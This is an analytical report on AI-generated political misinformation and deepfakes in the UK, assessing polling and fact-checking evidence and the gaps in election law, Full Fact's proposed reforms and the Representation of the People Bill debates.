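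Newer polling suggests more unease. YouGov surveyed UK adults for Full Fact at the end of March 2026 and found that 80% were concerned about political misinformation. Only 3% found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. Of those concerned, 48% said that over the past year misinformation had affected their trust in political institutions, 42% their confidence in free and fair elections, and 27% their likelihood of voting.

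Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) described the 48% as "nearly half the public", but it is about 38% of all adults, and the 27% is about 22%. These answers cover all political misinformation, and they record what people believe has influenced them. Someone who already distrusts politicians may blame misinformation for that distrust.

The harm from sexual deepfakes is much clearer. According to Stockwell, Channel 4 News reported three days before the vote that leading female politicians had been victims of deepfake pornography, and many of the women said they felt distressed or sick. This harm does not depend on how many voters see the material, so counting viral cases is a poor way to measure it. Stockwell also warned that women might become less willing to stand for election. This prediction is plausible, but Stockwell gave no example of a woman who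 had decided against standing.

Abuse of candidates is harder to attribute to deepfakes. The Turing centre observed spikes in online harassment of people targeted by the fakes, and Stockwell told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that deepfakes had caused violent comments against some MPs. At the same hearing, Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos cited an Electoral Commission survey in which 70% of candidates reported abuse. Of those, 65% said it came from online sources. But these figures cover abuse for any reason. Heather Iqbal, a Labour candidate, believed that abuse contributed to her defeat. The example she gave in Full Fact's 2025 report was being labelled a "Zionist and genocide agent", a kind of abuse that doesn't require AI.

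Looser moderation may have had more effect than deepfakes. Hanno Fenech of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, told the committee that abusive comments aimed at politicians had trebled after Meta announced a policy change in January 2025. The group had used software to classify about 8 million comments from the six months before and after the announcement. Politics also changed over that year, so the comparison does not prove that Meta's decision caused the increase.

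### The claim about cheapfakes

Full Fact bases its claim that cheapfakes misled voters on the Reeves clip and the Sunak supermarket image. Some people apparently believed the Sunak image, but believing that a prime minister once stood in front of an unfortunate sign is very different from changing one's vote. Full Fact also described cheapfakes as "obviously false", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that they misled voters.

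Full Fact applied a lower standard to cheapfakes than to deepfakes. It also had view counts for the fake audio and examples of people who seemed to believe it, yet it judged the effect of deepfakes "strictly limited". The Electoral Commission's figures on misleading information cannot settle the question because they do not separate edited clips from false statements. Full Fact could more safely have said that cheapfakes were easy to make and that politicians shared at least one.

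### What has changed since 2024

The amount of AI material Full Fact deals with has grown quickly. It suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). The charity said it was not trying to measure the change rigorously. According to an undated summary on its website, AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks.

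These numbers depend on what the fact-checkers choose to check, and a single theme can account for much of a month's total. Full Fact attributed part of the October figure to a surge in false claims about personal freedoms, and a few people can produce many such claims. GB News' *King Charles falsely shown discussing ‘political instability’ in AI fake videos* reported on a Full Fact analysis of videos about invented policies, including night-time curfews and a £500 levy on Christmas decorations. Four Facebook pages and four TikTok accounts had collected more than 8.4 million views. The rise from four to 27 is too large to dismiss, but it does not mean there was seven times as much AI misinformation in the country.

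Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 items that people in the UK saw between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026. Researchers from Full Fact and the University of Westminster judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They used a model from an earlier Westminster research project to assess whether each item could cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. They found that 46 items could and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so.

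The 46 items are possible harms, and an item could qualify because it might add to the effect of many similar claims. The researchers called their dataset a snapshot, so the 41% cannot be applied to AI misinformation in general. If the items came mainly from published fact checks, the share is probably too high, because fact-checkers look for harmful claims. The report opens by stating that more people are exposed to such material than ever before, which may well be true, but its 112 items cannot show this without an earlier sample for comparison.

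A study of posts on X also suggests that much AI misinformation is fairly light. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 misleading posts and found that the AI-generated ones were more often about entertaining subjects than the others. The data has its own bias, since it includes only posts that users had flagged through X's Community Notes.

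PoliticsHome reported that by the local and devolved elections of May 2026, researchers and politicians were less worried about one devastating clip than about the volume of synthetic content. Much of it did not imitate a real person, so it falls outside the usual meaning of "deepfake". One fake video showed voters in the street saying they would vote for Reform or Restore, according to Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026).

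BBC journalist Marianna Spring told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee about "decline porn", often AI-generated content that makes British cities look more run-down than they are. Quite a few people had told her that it affected how they voted. Others commented under AI videos that they knew the content was fake but agreed with it anyway, and a fact check is unlikely to change their minds. Spring's interviews are closer to evidence of an effect on votes than anything from 2024, but she did not choose her interviewees at random, and people are often wrong about why they voted a certain way.

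The largest figure from 2026 is an estimate that 16.5 million adults saw political deepfakes in the month before the May elections. It comes from a poll commissioned by Demos, which Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) describes as an online survey of 2,005 UK adults between 30 April and 6 May, weighted to match the population. Cooke (2026) reported that 30% of respondents remembered seeing deepfakes or other AI-made material online about a candidate or politician. The 16.5 million is that percentage applied to all UK adults. Demos said that deepfakes were "already flooding people's social media feeds", according to Lepper's *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates* (2026).

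Sampling error could move the estimate by about 1.1 million in either direction, but the wording of the question matters more. The question covered any AI-generated image of a politician, including those that deceived no one. Satire would count, and so would the two AI videos that an independent candidate in Glasgow shared of himself supposedly meeting voters. The survey was also online, which excluded people who do not use the internet, and it did not include invented fakes to test whether respondents falsely remembered seeing them. In the same elections, an Electoral Commission pilot flagged only ten posts of concern out of 900,000.

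The surveys also do not show whether exposure has grown since 2024, because each used a different question. The 30% is slightly above the quarter that the Electoral Commission found for the general election and slightly below the 34.1% that Sippy and colleagues found in June 2024.

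## Full Fact's calls for changes to the law, 2023 to 2026

Full Fact kept calling for rules on political deepfakes after concluding that deepfakes had little effect in the 2024 election. These positions are compatible because the case for new law depends less on how many fakes appeared in one campaign than on what the police, regulators and platforms could do about a damaging one, which is often very little at present.

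### What existing law covers

The UK has no specific offence of making a political deepfake, so prosecutors have to use laws written for other purposes. The closest fit is section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which makes it an offence to make or publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, before or during an election, in order to affect whether the candidate wins. Anyone who believed the statement and can show reasonable grounds for believing it has a defence. The penalty is a fine, but a winning candidate who commits the offence can also lose the seat, as the Labour MP Phil Woolas did in 2010 over false claims about an opponent.

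The word "personal" narrows the offence a good deal. The High Court upheld the ruling against Woolas but set aside one of the findings because it involved a statement about his opponent's political position. The offence would therefore probably cover a fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe, but probably not one of a candidate promising to raise taxes.

Full Fact's *Establish stronger rules to deal with political deepfakes*, a briefing for MPs, also says it is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a "statement" under section 106, which Parliament wrote in the era of printed leaflets. The ordinary meaning of the word seems wide enough, since a fake recording asserts that somebody said something. But until a court decides the point, police forces and platforms may interpret the law differently.

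The false communications offence in the Online Safety Act applies whether or not there is an election. The sender must know that the information is false, must intend it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience, and must have no reasonable excuse. The offence came into force in January 2024, two months after the police found that the Khan audio was not a crime.

Digital imprints show who is responsible for a video, but not whether it is genuine. Since November 2023, paid political adverts online have had to name the promoter and anyone on whose behalf the promoter is acting. The rule also covers unpaid campaign material from parties, candidates and certain other campaigners. A party could put its imprint on a deepfake of an opponent and still comply with the imprint rules.

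In May 2024 a Conservative minister, Viscount Camrose, told the Lords that existing offences "already address the use of deepfakes to malignly influence elections", according to Hansard's *Deepfakes* (2024). He named these two offences and a third, foreign interference, which requires a link to a foreign power. Each covers some deepfakes, but a British prankster who fakes a politician's speech between elections may not commit any of them.

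### The George Freeman video

In October 2025 a fake video showed George Freeman, the Conservative MP for Mid Norfolk, announcing that he was defecting to Reform UK. It spread widely on social media, and Freeman reported it to the police. The Metropolitan Police said the video did not meet the legal test for a crime (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*).

The false statements offence did not fit because Freeman was not a candidate. No general election was due until 2029, so it would have been hard to argue that whoever made the video was trying to affect one. Even during a campaign, a prosecutor would have had to argue that the video also attacked Freeman's personal character, perhaps by presenting him as disloyal, because changing party is a political act.

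The video does not meet the false communications offence's requirement of intent to cause harm. Its maker presumably knew that Freeman had not defected, but misleading his constituents or embarrassing his party is not psychological harm. Someone who wanted to help Reform, or simply to attract views, would not have had the required intent.

Freeman could have considered suing for defamation. Mortimer pointed out that such cases are expensive and that the accounts responsible are often anonymous. He also found no sign of a prosecution for malicious communications over a political deepfake.

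Full Fact used the Freeman video to show MPs why the law needed to change, but its proposals might not have covered the video. Adding deepfakes to section 106 would not have helped because Freeman was not a candidate, and Full Fact's proposed labelling rule would have applied only if a campaigner had published the video. Freeman wrote for PoliticsHome that deepfake tools allow anyone to steal and misuse a person's identity. A law against such misuse could cover his case whether or not an election was near, but it would also cover a comedian's impersonation unless Parliament made an exception.

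### What Full Fact proposed

Full Fact first sought voluntary commitments. Before the 2024 election, it asked parties to sign a pledge to campaign honestly. Full Fact told MPs in 2026 that four parties had signed, but Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats had not. It also joined Demos and others in a 2024 open letter asking parties to adopt rules on generative AI. Such commitments bind only the parties that make them, and anonymous accounts, not parties, had posted the fake recordings of Starmer and Khan. In its April 2024 report, Full Fact asked for legislation instead, but its main demand, on the Online Safety Act, covered much more than deepfakes.

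The proposals became more specific in 2025, when the government was preparing an elections bill. Full Fact asked for three changes that concerned deepfakes:

- Parliament would amend the false statements offence so that it expressly included deepfakes.
- Certain campaigners would have to put a "transparency marker" on material that manipulated a political figure's voice or image, or face civil sanctions.
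- The false statements offence would become a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, so that platforms had to assess and reduce the risk of people using their services to commit it.

The first of these concerns criminal law and the other two concern regulation. The Electoral Commission had asked for the criminal law change in April 2025. A month later the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs examining the safety of candidates, recommended a review of how to make the offence easier to enforce and whether it should cover more than personal character and conduct.

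In February 2026, in its paper on the Representation of the People Bill, Full Fact changed the order of its requests. It asked the government first to publish guidance on whether the false statements offence applied to AI-generated content, and wanted Parliament to amend the offence only if the offence did not cover such content. Guidance is quicker than an amendment and avoids implying that the present wording excludes deepfakes. But an amendment would be safer, because a court could disagree with the government's reading of the 1983 Act. Elsewhere in the paper, Full Fact still asked for the offence "to expressly include digitally manipulated and AI-generated content".

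Full Fact also changed its proposed marker. In the 2025 briefing and the February paper, the marker would have named the promoter and the person and party behind the material, which is little more than an imprint already does. For the bill's second reading, the first main debate in the Commons, Full Fact added the part a viewer would most need, a statement that the content "has been digitally altered".

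Even so, the marker would have missed most of the suspected deepfakes of 2024, because it applied only to campaigners. It might have covered the Conservatives' clip of Rachel Reeves, if simple editing of real footage counts as manipulation. But then almost every campaign video would need a marker, and voters would soon stop noticing them. A narrower definition could leave the clip, one of Full Fact's two main examples of a misleading cheapfake, unlabelled.

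Full Fact wanted the government's promised code of conduct for campaigning to be compulsory for registered parties, candidates and campaigners, and to set minimum standards of honesty and accuracy for political adverts, including those that used AI. A committee of experts from bodies such as the Advertising Standards Authority, the Electoral Commission and Ofcom would rule on breaches. Such a code could cover doubtful tax and mortgage figures as well as deepfakes, which fits what Full Fact found in 2024. But officials would be judging political claims during a campaign, and the main safeguard Full Fact proposed was a chair appointed independently of the government of the day.

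### The bill in Parliament

Labour had raised the subject repeatedly in opposition. In December 2023 David Lammy, then shadow foreign secretary, said the party would urgently introduce binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI, which he said "could be used to disrupt elections". Labour's Baroness Jones of Whitchurch asked the question that Camrose was answering in May 2024 (Hansard, 2024). Full Fact wrote in 2025 that the plan for binding regulation appeared to have stalled.

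Later that month, the day after Rishi Sunak called the election, a parliamentary committee on national security chaired by Labour's Margaret Beckett wrote to him. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a member of the committee, told the Lords in January 2025 that its letter had recommended making it illegal to create political deepfakes and was "still unanswered", according to Hansard's *Defending Democracy Taskforce Debate* (2025). Full Fact described the recommendation more cautiously, as a call for any future government to *consider* an offence of creating a *harmful* political deepfake.

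In July 2025 the Labour government said in a policy paper that misinformation was threatening British democracy. Days later Starmer told MPs he was "very worried" about its potential effect on future elections. But the Representation of the People Bill mainly addressed other issues. It lowered the voting age to 16, strengthened the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers and extended the imprint rules. It left out the promised code of conduct and a plan to require campaign material to name the party it was affiliated to. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told the committee examining the bill that it "falls significantly short of its original aims" (Full Fact, 2026).

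MPs debated the bill at second reading on 2 March 2026. According to Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill*, Zöe Franklin, a Liberal Democrat who had sat on the Speaker's Conference, wanted section 106 to "explicitly criminalise the use of AI and deepfakes to smear candidates". Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, and Lisa Smart, a Liberal Democrat, then tabled new clauses 10 and 18, which took up Full Fact's proposals on labelling and the false statements offence. Justin Madders, also Labour, tabled four more on the conduct code and its regulator.

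Full Fact helped to draft an amendment that would have required platforms to support media literacy, which could have included labelling AI-generated content. Parliament's Public Bill Office, which decides whether MPs can table an amendment, rejected it. The office ruled that the bill's purpose did not extend to Ofcom's functions or to new duties on online services. It also rejected another group's proposal for an Ofcom code on the abuse of candidates, so MPs could not debate either amendment.

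On 16 April the minister Samantha Dixon said the government was developing an updated code of conduct with the Electoral Commission and the Speaker's Conference (Hansard, 2026), but she did not say it would be binding. When the bill returned to the full Commons on 2 September, the debate opened with a government clause to stop parties accepting donations in cryptocurrency, according to Hansard. The bill went to the Lords the next day (UK Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026).

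Peers discussed deepfakes again in the debate of 30 November, and several called for a ban on AI-generated fake video or audio of politicians and candidates. Baroness Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited the Freeman video and another from the same month, in which Catherine Connolly seemed to withdraw from Ireland's presidential election days before the vote. The government rejected a ban. According to Mortimer, its reason was that there was no "reliable" way of telling what is real online.

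### Whether unreliable detection rules out an offence

The objection is strong against an offence defined by technology. If Parliament banned AI-generated videos of politicians, prosecutors would have to prove that a video was made with AI. Full Fact could not establish that for the best-known British clips, and it distrusts detection tools for good reason. The offence would also not cover anyone who used an impersonator or spliced real recordings together, even though the effect on voters could be the same.

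An offence defined by falsity and intent avoids most of this difficulty. Section 106 requires proof that a statement about a candidate is false, and any kind of evidence will do. Freeman could testify that he had not defected, and Reform could confirm it. Connolly was still standing for election. Proving either video's claim false did not require analysing the footage. Unlike fact-checkers, the police can also seize a suspect's computer, where they might find the files used to make a fake.

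Parliament has already accepted this approach for sexual deepfakes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence to create them without consent. The offence depends on what the image appears to show and whether the person agreed to it, so a prosecutor does not need to identify the software. Ministers went ahead with the offence despite the weakness of AI detectors.

Part of the objection still holds, as the audio of Wes Streeting supposedly dismissing Palestinian deaths shows. The clip fits section 106 rather well, since he was a candidate, the election was days away and the words reflected on his character. But the conversation was supposedly private, so without the maker's files or a confession, the case might depend on his denial, and a jury or magistrate would have to be sure that the recording was false. Prosecutors would also have to identify the account holder and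 deal with the defence of reasonable belief. That defence would protect many people who only shared the clip, and it should, because they had no reliable way to check it either.

The difficulty is greatest for platforms, which would have to judge posts within hours. A minister said in September 2025 that the Online Safety Act already covers false statements about candidates. Full Fact replied that the offence was missing from both the Act's list of priority offences and Ofcom's guidance on judging illegal content, so platforms had little reason to act on it. Full Fact is right, but making it a priority offence would press companies to decide quickly whether a leaked recording was fake, and a cautious company might remove a real one.

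Full Fact drafted a second duty that would reduce this risk. The largest platforms would have to assess at least once a year how their services might harm elections and public debate, and then take proportionate steps, such as changing how they recommend posts. The draft says this duty does not require them to determine whether individual items are accurate. Full Fact expected the Public Bill Office to reject this amendment too.

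Ministers have doubts about detection, but the Electoral Commission piloted detection software during the May 2026 elections. The pilot flagged very few posts, and the Commission plans to issue rapid alerts on a three-hour timescale. Full Fact checked images shared by candidates in those elections for Google's SynthID watermark. In both cases, the software could be useful without being reliable enough to convict anyone, because a person can check what it flags. But the low count doesn't show how many fakes the pilot missed, and three hours is not long to investigate a recording like the Streeting clip. In that time, the Commission could often say only that a post was suspect.

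### Satire and free expression

A blanket ban would also prohibit much harmless material, including the Minecraft video in which a fake Nigel Farage attacked Sunak. The threat of prosecution might discourage people from mocking the powerful, and politicians would have a motive to report jokes that hurt them.

Full Fact says Parliament should draft any amendment carefully "to protect satire, parody and legitimate political expression". This is a sensible aim, but it leaves the drafters to decide how far calling something a joke should count as a defence. The man behind the account to which the BBC traced the Khan audio could use a complete defence, but with no defence at all, a satirist could be prosecuted because some viewers didn't recognise the satire.

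The existing wording of section 106 handles satire better than a special exemption would. Nobody could reasonably take the Minecraft video as a statement of fact about Sunak, so it would fall outside the offence without an exemption. A realistic fake recording of a private conversation does amount to a statement of fact, even if its maker later says it was a joke. Courts would decide borderline cases by asking what an ordinary viewer would have understood, as judges already do in libel cases.

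Widening the offence beyond personal character, as the Speaker's Conference suggested considering, would be riskier. The wider offence could cover fake defections and invented policy promises during a campaign, but it could also turn ordinary arguments about a candidate's record into police matters. Parliament could limit that risk by applying the wider rule only to fabricated words or actions, however they were produced, and not to disputed descriptions of real ones.
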